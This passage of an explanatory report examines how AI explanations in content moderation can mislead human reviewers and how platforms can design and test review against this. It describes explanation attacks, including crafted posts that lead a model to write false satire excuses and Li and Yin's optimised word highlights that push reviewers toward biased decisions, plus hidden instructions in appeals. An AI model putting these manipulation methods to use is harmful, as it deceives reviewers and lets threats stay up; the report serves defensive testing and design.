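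More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw advice from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75 percent of the cars, and half also saw its reasons.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
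| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points, mostly because people agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. People did not get better at recognising bad advice. The small drop in the second row could be due to chance.

Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. Seeing these reduced how often they rejected wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. The effect appeared when the two verdicts agreed, although in this experiment agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. A platform that tells reviewers "both models agree" could have the same problem, particularly if one crafted post can fool both models.

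These results give a rough idea of what an explanation attack might achieve. In the earlier worked example, the filter sent reviewers 20 of every 100 harmful posts, and misleading explanations raised the share they wrongly cleared by an invented 20 percentage points, which kept 4 more harmful posts up. With the 14-point loss that Si and colleagues measured, the attack would keep up 2.8 more, though that loss includes the effect of the verdict. With the 2.3-point drop in the car experiment, it would keep up about 0.5 more, and the true figure could be zero. Neither study used explanations designed to mislead, so a skilled attacker might do better. But a moderator who knows the policy might be harder to fool than a crowdworker.

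### Measuring overreliance

Researchers call it overreliance when someone accepts AI advice that is wrong. A simple count of these cases can overstate the AI's influence, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, therefore had people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. One of their measures, relative self-reliance, is:

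**relative self-reliance = correct first decisions kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first decisions followed by wrong advice**

Suppose the AI wrongly passes 100 disguised threats. A reviewer recognises 80 of them before seeing the AI's advice, but flags only 60 of those 80 after reading its rationales. Relative self-reliance is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. If the reviewer also passes the other 20, counting every passed threat as overreliance would give 40 cases, including 20 that the reviewer had already missed before seeing the advice.

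The measure ignores those 20 cases, so it misses an attack that only keeps a reviewer's own mistake in place. Casolin and colleagues also use a second ratio, relative AI reliance, which shows how often correct advice rescues a wrong first decision:

**relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions changed after correct advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by correct advice**

If correct advice would have led the reviewer to flag 12 of the 20 missed threats, this ratio is 0.60. An attack that replaces the correct advice with a false reassurance lets those 12 through as well. In total, the attack lets through 32 threats that a reviewer with correct advice would have caught: the 20 that the reviewer dropped and these 12. This assumes that correct advice never leads the reviewer to abandon a correct decision.

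In the experiment with 274 participants, no style of explanation improved either kind of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that showed similar examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand. Teams that show reviewers similar past cases should therefore test whether those cases make the AI's mistakes more convincing.

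Earlier studies conflict on whether explanations cause overreliance, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowdworkers. Differences in the task probably account for some of the disagreement. An explanation can help reviewers who can check it against the post, but those who can't must judge it by how plausible it sounds.

How much an explanation misleads people also depends on the kind of error it contains. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model even when it was wrong, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this reliance. Danry and colleagues found that people believed deceptive explanations less when the reason didn't support the conclusion. For example, "the author often posts about boxing" doesn't establish that a particular threat is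 about boxing.

In Sekwenz and colleagues' study of illegal-content reports, the odds of choosing the correct law were about ten times higher when the AI's wrong suggestion was irrelevant than when it was close to the right one. A test that uses only absurd explanations will therefore make reviewers seem harder to mislead than they are. Tests should also include explanations that are consistent and relevant but wrong.

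### Choosing highlights to influence people

The attacks on word highlights described earlier tried to change the scores without considering how people would react to them. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin instead tried to find highlights that would lead people to a chosen decision.

One of Li and Yin's four tasks was to judge whether a piece of text was toxic. They had 42 people do this while seeing an AI's verdict and word highlights. They then trained a small neural network to predict each person's decision from the text, the verdict and the highlights, and it was correct 76 percent of the time. To create misleading highlights, a program started with random word scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision the attacker wanted. The scores still had to support the AI's verdict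 overall, so that the highlights wouldn't obviously contradict it. This process didn't need access to the AI model.

The manipulated highlights were meant to make people call texts about white people toxic and similar texts about Black people harmless. Li and Yin compared 65 people who saw these highlights with 173 who saw genuine ones from LIME or SHAP. The manipulation increased the difference in false alarms between texts about white people and texts about Black people, but the increase was only marginally significant, meaning that chance would produce one this large up to one time in ten. They report no significant effect on missed toxic texts, the error that whitewashing depends on.

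The effects were clearer in the other tasks. Manipulated scores widened the gap in false alarms between the sexes when people predicted incomes, and between races when they predicted reoffending. In a task about political bias in text, the scores widened the gap between parties in how often people missed biased passages. Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as useful and transparent as the genuine ones, so a platform couldn't count on reviewers to complain.

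This attacker needs far more access than someone who writes posts. They need the ability to replace the highlights shown to reviewers, and records of how reviewers responded to earlier highlights. A dishonest employee or supplier might have both. An operator should therefore protect its logs of reviewers' decisions as well as the software that produces explanations.

When Li and Yin used the same method to choose highlights that would lead people towards the decision most likely to be right, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. It didn't rise for toxicity, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80 percent of the time. That high starting point may also be why the harmful version had only a weak effect on toxicity decisions.

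### Evidence from professional moderators

The best evidence on real moderators comes from Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. In their study, 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 English posts from a public hate-speech collection. The moderators saw only the text for a third of the posts, and for another third they also saw the rule that the post supposedly broke, which the researchers call a generic explanation. The remaining third had structured explanations, which marked the relevant words and labelled their role, such as the target of an insult or a dehumanising comparison.

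Structured explanations cut the average time moderators spent on each post by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent, from about 18.14 seconds without them. Generic explanations made no difference. Nine moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations, thirteen showed no clear change and three became slower. All three slower moderators had started the experiment with structured explanations, so they may still have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

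Saving just over a second per post lets the same team review about 8 percent more posts. In the earlier example of attackers flooding a queue, a team that could decide 2,000 cases a day received 2,500 and fell behind by 500. With 8 percent more capacity, it would decide 2,160 and fall behind by 340. Faster review also improves security because urgent cases wait less. Of the moderators, 84 percent preferred the structured explanations to the alternatives.

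The increase in speed didn't measurably reduce accuracy, even when the explanation was wrong. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately included two kinds of error. A tenth of the posts broke no rule but came with a false claim that they did. In one, the author quoted an insult to women and told the person who said it to shut up, and the explanation marked the insult but not the objection. Another tenth were hateful, but the explanation gave the wrong reason. With 25 moderators judging 80 posts of each kind in each setting, a large effect on accuracy would probably have been visible.

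This is encouraging evidence against the effectiveness of smearing, and of attacks that leave the verdict correct but change the reason. The experiment didn't test whitewashing, because every explanation gave reasons why the post broke a rule. No published experiment appears to have given professional moderators a persuasive reason to clear a harmful post. The researchers edited the false explanations to look plausible, but didn't choose them for persuasiveness. They also told the moderators to judge the post and not the explanation, which may have made the moderators more careful.

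The time saving also depends on good explanations. The study used explanations from human annotators because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score of only 53 percent. Current language models may do better, but the study doesn't show whether their explanations would save as much time.

Besides saving time, explanations might make moderation less distressing for moderators, who read upsetting material all day. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023) used crowdworkers in place of moderators to study explanations of anti-Asian hate speech. It compared word highlights with counterfactual explanations, which show how a post would have to change to get a different verdict. Explanations might reduce differences in perceived workload between groups of reviewers, but counterfactual explanations involved a trade-off between unequal discomfort and unequal labelling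 time. Operators choosing a format should therefore check how it affects the people the hate targets, as well as average speed.

Eighty percent of the Snapchat moderators said they looked at generic explanations only when in doubt. With structured explanations, 60 percent said they used them consistently and another 32 percent when in doubt. The moderators said the most common causes of doubt in their regular work were slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context. A reviewer can't easily check whether an explanation is true in those cases, so an attacker who writes in obscure slang might get a false explanation read by someone who is already unsure.

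## Designing human review that withstands misleading explanations

A platform can rarely be sure that an explanation on the review screen is right, but it controls which cases people review, what they see and in what order, and who checks their decisions. Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from tasks other than moderation, mostly with members of the public, so a platform should test each choice with its own reviewers before adopting it.

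### Which cases go to people

Platforms usually escalate posts the model is unsure about. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and a crafted post can make it confident in the wrong answer.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this kind of routing with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public. The questions covered factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. The model alone was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3 percent, a gain that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so perfect routing could have reached about 78 percent, but the model's confidence did not identify those questions. On the three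 sets of deception questions, its confidence did not predict whether it was right. People did slightly better than the model on one of those sets, where they noticed social manipulation that it missed. Routing by confidence may therefore miss the cases where people add the most.

A designer therefore needs other reasons to escalate a post. Sensible ones are the severity of the possible harm, a user report about a post the filter passed, disagreement between two models, and a verdict that relies on an exception, such as satire, supported only by the words of the post's author. These reasons follow from the attacks described earlier, but nobody seems to have compared them.

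The platform should also check some posts that the filter passed with high confidence. Suppose it passes a million posts a day and one in 1,000 uses a new trick. At 18 seconds each, checking a random 1,000 takes five hours and has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one example. If all the posts with the trick claim to be satire, and 20,000 passed posts make that claim, a random 1,000 of those would include about 50 examples. A small random sample of all passed posts is still useful, because it can catch tricks that fit no existing category.

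Every extra case escalated to human review takes reviewers' time and gives a misleading explanation another chance to mislead a reviewer, so a platform that escalates more has to get the rest of the review procedure right.

### A first judgement before the AI's

The reviewer can examine the post, the photograph and the surrounding conversation, and record a decision before seeing any AI output. A misleading explanation then has to change a judgement the reviewer has already made.

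Reviewers who judge a post before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled by it. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Everyone answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Doctors whose first answer differed from a wrong AI diagnosis switched to the AI's answer 26 percent of the time if they trusted the AI highly, and 8 percent if they trusted it less. Participants almost always kept a first answer that matched the AI's, so judging first doesn't correct a mistake that the AI shares. No group saw the AI's answer straight away, so the experiments can't show how much judging first helped.

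The more certain benefit is a record of which explanations changed reviewers' decisions. Whenever a reviewer marks a post as a threat and then clears it after reading the AI's rationale, the system can send the case to a second person.

Requiring reviewers to judge a post before they see the AI's answer probably gives up the time that explanations would otherwise save. Structured explanations made the Snapchat moderators slightly faster, but they can save little time for a reviewer who has already read and judged the post. The requirement also fails if reviewers click anything to reach the AI's answer, or if the screen reveals that answer early, as a queue named "likely false alarms" would.

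### Factual sub-questions

A reviewer can accept the AI's answer to a broad question like "Is this a threat?" without checking it. This is harder when the reviewer has to answer a list of smaller questions by checking each one against the post.

Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of help on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model split each question into about nine sub-questions, people answered those where its confidence was low, and the model combined all the sub-answers into a final answer.

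Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to overreliance. It may also be partly because the AI's second answer was often wrong when its first was, so people may not have been shown the right one. That can't happen when the only choices are to keep or remove a post. But participants also tended to favor the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right, and this could happen with any pair of answers.

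Sub-questions showed no such asymmetry. But the paper contradicts itself about whether people saw the model's proposed answers to the sub-questions, so we can't tell whether hiding those answers made the difference. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 42 points on expert science questions. On the long texts, the model passed only 0.5 percent of the sub-questions to people, so they probably contributed little to the gain.

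The gain was zero on all three sets of deception questions. The model had generated sub-questions about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A moderation model could make the same mistake with a threat labelled as satire if its sub-questions covered only the subject of the satire.

Policy staff should therefore write the questions in advance, one set for each rule. For threats, they might be:

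- Does the post refer to a real person, by name or in a picture?
- Does it mention physical harm, and a time or place?
- Does anything other than the author's own description show that it is a joke?
- Does the author endorse the harm, or quote someone else?

The reviewer should answer these questions without seeing the model's answers, then combine their own answers into a decision rather than leaving that to the model. This adds a minute or more to each case, which is too much for routine posts. The questions will also miss any new kind of harm they don't cover, so the list should end with an open question.

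### When the explanation appears

After the reviewer makes a first judgement, the system could show the AI's explanation only if the AI disagrees or the reviewer asks for it. When they agree, an explanation that may be wrong can only make the reviewer more confident.

A misleading explanation can do harm when the reviewer and the AI disagree, so some designs slow the reviewer down or add a reason to doubt the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried both when a participant's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. One group had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision. Another saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. The pause reduced overreliance on the AI in the science-question task, the only one in which they tested it. Counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 percent across both tasks, and final decisions became more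 accurate.

Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the AI overstated its confidence, highly trusting participants did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none, perhaps because people stop reading a warning that always appears. A platform would therefore have to know when a reviewer's trust is too high. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't infer trust accurately from behaviour and had to ask participants about it after every question. Their participants also learned the right answer each time, which moderators rarely do.

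A simpler but untested approach is to trigger a pause when a reviewer is about to replace their first judgement with the AI's. A ten-second pause on every case would lengthen an 18-second review by more than half, but limiting it to these reversals would add little time overall.

The system can also argue against the reviewer's reasoning. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) studied 893 people who wrote notes adding context to political posts, as users do in X's Community Notes. GPT-4 then supported, restated or argued against each note, and the writers revised their notes. Another 1,354 people rated the notes' helpfulness. Writers were less likely to engage with counterarguments, but those who did were the most likely to improve their notes. These writers may have been more willing or able to begin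 with, and the ratings measured helpfulness rather than whether a reviewer's decision was correct.

In moderation, a counterargument to the reviewer's decision can repeat the attacker's misleading explanation. If the reviewer rightly wants to remove a threat, the obvious counterargument is the poster's claim that it was satire. The counterargument should therefore include any evidence from outside the post that supports the claim, or a note that there is none.

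### Arguments for both labels

The system can show the reviewer the best case for removing a post beside the best case for keeping it, instead of defending one verdict. An attacker who supplies a false excuse then influences one argument, and the reviewer still sees the other.

The strongest evidence for showing reviewers arguments on both sides comes from the German study of illegal-content reports by Sekwenz and colleagues. People who saw both sides resisted wrong advice much better than those who saw a single suggestion, though they took about half a minute longer.

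In the hate-speech study by Wang and colleagues, short arguments for both labels left the average ratings almost unchanged. Longer, step-by-step arguments for both labels moved the averages by at most 0.15 points on a five-point scale, which could be chance. Some people could still have been misled, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Wang and colleagues counted many changed labels with the short pair and fewer with the long pair, though ordinary disagreement between raters could explain much of that count.

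The long pair of arguments averaged 173 words, against 75 for the short pair, and ran past the bottom of the screen on some phones. Of the 300 people who rated tweets with the long pair, 69 did not scroll through it. They may have read only the argument that the tweet was hateful, which came first. Leaving them out reduced the number of changed labels further, but the people who scrolled may have been more careful in general. A review screen should fit both arguments without scrolling and vary which comes first.

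Giving both sides equal space can also make a weak case look stronger than it is. For hateful tweets, people who saw a single short argument rated the correct one more persuasive than the false one, at 3.60 against 2.33 out of 5. For non-hateful tweets, they rated the false argument more persuasive, at 3.37 against 3.03. Showing both sides may therefore protect better against explanations that excuse hateful posts than against those that make non-hateful posts look hateful. The system shouldn't invent a defence of an openly violent threat when nobody has offered one.

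### An independent second review

A second reviewer helps most if their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, so the second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision, the AI's verdict or the AI's explanation.

Asking more people doesn't help when a trick works on most of them. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, majority answers were right 49.9 percent of the time, compared with 43.5 percent for individual answers. On the deception questions, however, the majority did better on only one of the three sets, no better on another and slightly worse on the third.

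Suppose that in the earlier worked example, a reviewer who sees a misleading explanation wrongly clears 35 percent of harmful posts, while one who doesn't see it wrongly clears 15 percent. The platform assigns each post to one reviewer of each kind, and a third reviewer, who also doesn't see the explanation, settles disagreements. If their mistakes are unrelated, this process wrongly clears about 11 percent of harmful posts and sends 40 percent to the third reviewer. Most of the improvement comes from hiding the explanation, since a single reviewer who doesn't see it wrongly clears only 15 percent. But if explanations were usually right, hiding them would also take away useful help on ordinary posts.

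Waiting for agreement also takes time. On Community Notes, a note appears only when people who usually disagree rate it helpful. According to earlier research that Mohammadi and Yasseri cite, only 13.55 percent of posts with a proposed note display one, and notes take 26 hours on average to appear. A moderation team can work faster because it assigns reviewers, but if a threat is urgent, the platform may have to hide the post during the second review.

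### Planted test cases

A planted case is a post that the platform puts in the queue with a misleading explanation, already knowing the correct decision. Planted cases show whether reviewers catch bad advice during ordinary work, when they aren't expecting a test.

No published study seems to have tried this kind of training with moderators. The nearest evidence comes from *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), in which 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that highlighted words. Some participants first practised on eight cases, half of them with wrong advice. They had to decide whether the AI was right and correct its highlights, and then they learned the answers. The exercise made them rely less on the AI but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

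Reviewers may have learned from the practice cases that the AI was right only about half the time. Planted cases should therefore be rare, and feedback should also cover cases where the AI's advice was correct. If one case in 50 were planted, these cases would take up about 2 percent of review time.

That rate of planted cases is enough to measure a team but not to rank individuals. If a reviewer handles 80 percent of 25 planted cases correctly, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. For a team with the same score on 400 cases, it is about 4 points. The measurement also fails if reviewers learn to recognise the planted posts, perhaps because they mention old news. The system must not apply decisions on planted posts to real accounts or include them in the training data.

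### Checking feedback before it changes a model

When a platform trains its next filter on reviewers' decisions, an explanation that misleads a reviewer may also make that filter worse. No one seems to have published a test of a procedure for checking moderators' feedback before training on it.

An average error rate is a poor safeguard because it can hide errors concentrated in one kind of post. Suppose a month's 10,000 decisions include 40 threats that their authors called satire, and misled reviewers wrongly cleared 24 of them. Those errors make up 0.24 percent of the decisions, so a random check of 500 would find about one. Yet 60 percent of the examples of such threats that the filter learns from would be mislabelled. The audit should therefore group decisions by the reason given and check more decisions from groups where reviewers often reversed their first judgement.

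For difficult posts, the platform could train the model only on decisions that two people reached without seeing the AI's explanation. Otherwise, the training data would partly consist of decisions influenced by the model's own explanations. Before releasing a new model, the platform should compare it with the old one on a fixed set of posts, including known attacks, and keep the old one ready in case the new one does worse.

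These checks delay corrections, so a new trick may work for longer. Requiring agreement can also discard a correct minority view. If only one of two reviewers knows a dialect, the disagreement between them may be the most useful feedback the platform receives, and the platform should send it to another speaker of the dialect.

### What users must be told and what platforms can withhold

People need to know the reasons for a moderation decision to appeal it effectively, but an attacker can use those reasons to learn which words to change or which excuse failed. The Digital Services Act partly resolves this conflict in the European Union, and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the act as in force.

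Under Article 17, in the official text from the Council of the EU (2022), a hosting service must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a user's post, cuts off their payments or suspends their account. This applies whether the post was illegal or only broke the platform's rules. The statement has to cover:

- what the platform did, and where relevant for how long and in which territory
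- the facts it relied on, and where relevant whether it acted on a report
- any use of automation in finding the content or making the decision
- the law or rule concerned, and why the content breaks it
- how to contest the decision

The duty has few exceptions. It doesn't apply if the platform has no contact details for the user, if it is carrying out certain official orders, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The Act's introduction mentions bots and fake accounts in connection with the last exception, but the content has to be commercial, so the fifty fake accounts calling for a councillor's resignation would apparently be entitled to statements of reasons.

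When a platform leaves a reported post up, Article 16 requires it to notify the person who reported the post of the decision and disclose any automation used, but the post's author receives no statement. On platforms above the small-business threshold, the person who reported the post can complain, just as an author can complain about a removal. Complaints can therefore expose both smearing and whitewashing, provided that someone reported the whitewashed post.

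Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives people at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. The original decision can be fully automated, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means". The article doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a complaint or what they must see, so a hurried reviewer who approves the AI's draft might satisfy its wording while providing little protection. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to reach a non-binding decision.

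Article 17 has no security exception, but its list of required information doesn't include the filter's score, its thresholds, the word highlights or the model's full rationale. A platform can therefore probably withhold them, as long as the statement is as specific as reasonably possible and lets the user contest the decision. The platform may name the person who reported the post only where strictly necessary. "Your post broke our rules" would not be specific enough. A statement that identifies the rule and explains how the post breaks it gives the user something to answer without revealing how close the post came to passing.

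The statement sent to the user should be based on the grounds the final reviewer recorded. If the platform copies the model's rationale instead, it may give the user a reason that played no part in the decision and show an attacker exactly what the model writes.

Attackers can also learn from other people's cases. Online platforms above the small-business threshold must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public, machine-readable database. They must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy at least once a year. Both help outsiders find mistakes, but the database could also help attackers study which reasons a platform gives most often.

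Under the Act, a platform must warn people who often submit manifestly unfounded reports or complaints, and then temporarily stop processing their submissions if they continue. It has to consider how many they sent, what share were unfounded, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what they intended. A submission is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that it has no basis without any real analysis. The rule therefore helps against a flood of absurd appeals, but it doesn't cover a single carefully written lie.

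On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's commitments on reports and complaints legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that people who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Honest users will be able to show context that the first reviewer lacked, but attackers will also have more room for false arguments, hidden instructions and forged screenshots. Reports will require less writing, since users will be able to choose a common category instead of writing a legal explanation.

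### One post under two procedures

Suppose the post about the councillor now reads, "He's going to get killed on Saturday and I've got a front-row seat. #satire #councildebate". The post might be a prediction about a debate. The filter can't classify it with confidence, so it sends the post to review with the rationale "Satirical comment about the councillor's performance in Saturday's debate."

Under the weak procedure, the reviewer sees the rationale first. It explains every odd word in the post, so the reviewer clears the post in half a minute. That decision enters the training data. When somebody reports the post that evening, a language model closes the report because a person has already cleared the post.

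Under the stronger procedure, the first reviewer sees only the post, the photograph and the replies, and records "possible threat, unsure". The reviewer then answers the fixed questions about what supports the joke apart from the author's own description. The council's calendar shows no debate on Saturday, only a public meeting where the councillor will speak to residents. Next, the reviewer sees the arguments for both labels, and the only evidence for satire is the two hashtags. A second reviewer, who gets the post and the calendar but no verdict, also decides to remove the post.

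The times below are illustrative, in reviewer minutes.

| Step | Weak procedure | Stronger procedure |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer reads the case | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixed questions and calendar check | – | 2.0 |
| Arguments for both labels | – | 0.5 |
| Second reviewer | – | 1.5 |
| Recording the grounds | – | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Reviewing 2,000 cases a day at half a minute each takes 1,000 minutes. Using the stronger procedure for the 100 most serious or doubtful cases would raise the total to 1,500 minutes, and using it for every case would raise it to 11,000.

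The careful review can also lead the platform to suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, which the weak procedure would never have done. Article 18 then requires the platform to inform the authorities promptly.

The author receives a statement that cites the rule on threats, quotes "get killed on Saturday" and explains that the platform found no debate on that date. The statement leaves out the filter's score and the list of fixed questions. If the calendar omitted a real debate, the author can appeal with the announcement, and a reviewer can check it with the organiser instead of trusting a screenshot.

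But the author has also learned that somebody checks the date. Next time they could wait for a Saturday when the councillor really is due to debate, and then even the stronger procedure might leave the post up.

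## Testing the whole system before relying on it

Testing the parts of such a procedure separately doesn't show how well the whole procedure withstands attack. Suppose a platform runs two tests on 100 threats, half of them open and half veiled. In the first, crafted wording leads the model to write a false excuse for 40 of the threats. In the second, researchers write the false excuses themselves. These don't change how reviewers judge open threats, but they raise wrong clearances of veiled ones by 40 percentage points, an average of 20 points across all 100 threats. Multiplying the two results gives an estimate of 8 more threats wrongly cleared. But the true figure would be 0 if the model's 40 false excuses were all for open threats, and 16 if they were all for veiled ones.

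Different kinds of test can also produce different results for the same system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, tested AI applications with fixed prompts, with people trying to break the rules, and with people using the application normally. A meal planner scored 6.3 out of 10 for risk with fixed prompts, but 3.4 and 2.8 in the two tests with people. An application meant to avoid television spoilers scored lower with fixed prompts (2.3) than under attack (3.6) or in normal use (4.3).

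Easier substitutes for real decisions are unreliable too. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca and Gajos, 2020) reports experiments in which neither people's ability to predict an AI's answer from its explanation nor their ratings of trust showed how well they would decide with its help.

No published study appears to have tested the whole chain, from a crafted post to a moderator's decision. Research on attacks rarely includes people. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers on inputs altered to fool AI models and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors. They narrowed the list with keywords and an automatic comparison, so they may have missed some.

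### An experiment with four groups

In an end-to-end test, authorised testers alter harmful posts and touch nothing else. The platform runs the original and altered versions through its current system, and its own model writes an explanation for each. Nobody edits or selects the explanations. Chance then assigns trained reviewers to one of four groups:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
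|---|---|---|
| Original post | A | B |
| Altered post | C | D |

Each letter stands for the share of harmful posts that reviewers in that group wrongly clear. C − A is the effect of the new wording on reviewers who see no explanation. B − A is the effect of explanations on posts that nobody has altered. The effect that an explanation attack adds is:

**extra effect of the explanation = (D − C) − (B − A)**

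Before the experiment, policy experts should label the original and altered versions of each post, without seeing any AI output and with as much time as they need. If they decide that an altered post no longer breaks a rule, clearing it is not an error.

If the normal review screen shows the model's verdict, all four groups should see it, so that the two columns differ only in the explanation. Any change in the verdict then counts as part of the effect of the wording. The comparison should include only pairs in which the system sends both versions to review. Testers should separately count the altered posts that the filter passes, since those are successful evasion attacks.

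The test should use the platform's own reviewers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) covers 22 experiments on when people rely on AI advice, 20 of which used participants without relevant expertise. The reviewers should also work under their usual time pressure. Moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds per decision, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025).

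As with planted cases, the platform should scatter the test cases thinly among ordinary ones. In computer simulations, Fan and colleagues found that more frequent attacks were not always more effective, and attacks worked best when timed to moments of high trust. If one case in ten is a test, a reviewer has to judge 200 cases to complete 20 tests. That takes an hour at 18 seconds per case, roughly the average for the Snapchat moderators.

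### Telling an explanation attack from an ambiguous post

The table shows four invented results, as percentages of harmful posts wrongly cleared.

| Result | A: original, no explanation | B: original, explanation | C: altered, no explanation | D: altered, explanation | Extra effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | 15 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Poor explanations | 15 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
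| Attack that misleads | 15 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Attack that removes help | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

In the first row, reviewers find the altered posts harder to judge with or without an explanation. The testers have found wording that confuses people, and clearer rules or more context might help. Testers who compared only A with D would have wrongly attributed the ten-point rise to the explanation.

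In the second row, the model's explanations mislead reviewers even when nobody has altered the post, so the platform has a serious problem that no attacker caused.

The third row shows the clearest example of an explanation attack. Reviewers recognise the altered threat as easily as the original when they judge it without the model's explanation, but the explanation leads some of them to approve it.

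The last row is easier to overlook, because reviewers with the explanation do no worse than reviewers without one. Honest explanations would have cut their errors from 15 to 5 percent, but the altered wording removes that benefit. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes one way this can happen, called human error confirmation, in which the attacker makes the model agree with a mistake the person has already made.

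Real results will usually mix these patterns, so someone who doesn't know which posts were altered should also read the explanations and record whether each gives a false reason. If the extra effect comes mainly from posts whose explanations give a false reason, an explanation attack is the likely cause. If the effect is just as large for posts with accurate explanations, the cause is probably something else, such as explanations that are too long to read.

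### What to measure

The main measure is wrong clearances, the share of harmful posts that reviewers clear. The experiment should also record:

- **Wrong removals.** This is the share of harmless posts that reviewers remove. The ordinary cases should include real satire and people quoting abuse, because a defence that makes reviewers distrust every claim of satire would reduce wrong clearances while silencing honest users.
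- **Changes from a first judgement.** If the platform's procedure asks for a first judgement, the test should record how often reviewers abandon a correct one and how often they correct a wrong one. Reviewers without an explanation need the same chance to look again, since some people change their minds without any new information. If the live procedure has no first judgement, adding one for the test would change the thing being tested.
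- **Review time.** An attack that doubles the time per case can fill a queue even if reviewers make no extra mistakes.
- **Results by language and by the group a post targets.** As in the filter test, the average alone isn't enough.

This last measure needs more data than most tests collect. Suppose a group makes 482 decisions spread evenly over six languages. Each language then has about 80, and an error rate of 15 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 points. To get a reliable answer for each language, the platform has to plan a large enough sample in each.

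Altering posts tests whitewashing better than smearing, because an attacker who wants someone else's post removed can't edit that post. To test smearing, testers can write false reports about harmless posts and use the same four groups, with an honest report in place of the original post.

### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose reviewers wrongly clear 15 percent of altered posts without the explanation, and the platform wants to detect a rise to 25 percent with it. The usual aim is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two percentages:

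**n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ is 0.15 and p₂ is 0.25. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent targets. The result is 7.85 × 0.315 ÷ 0.01, or about 247 independent decisions per group.

Decisions by the same reviewer aren't independent, because some reviewers are stricter than others. The earlier formula for discounting coordinated reports therefore applies. With 20 decisions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the test needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many decisions, a factor called the design effect. That makes about 482 decisions per group, from about 25 reviewers. A small error in the correlation changes this number considerably. The test would need 341 decisions per group at a correlation of 0.02 and 716 at 0.10. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*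 describes how hard it is to get a sound estimate in advance. This is easier for a platform, which can calculate the correlation from its reviewers' past decisions.

The platform could instead give each reviewer some cases of every kind. Differences in how strict the reviewers are would then largely cancel out, and the test would need fewer decisions. But a reviewer who spots one misleading explanation may distrust the next honest one, which would make the difference between the groups harder to measure.

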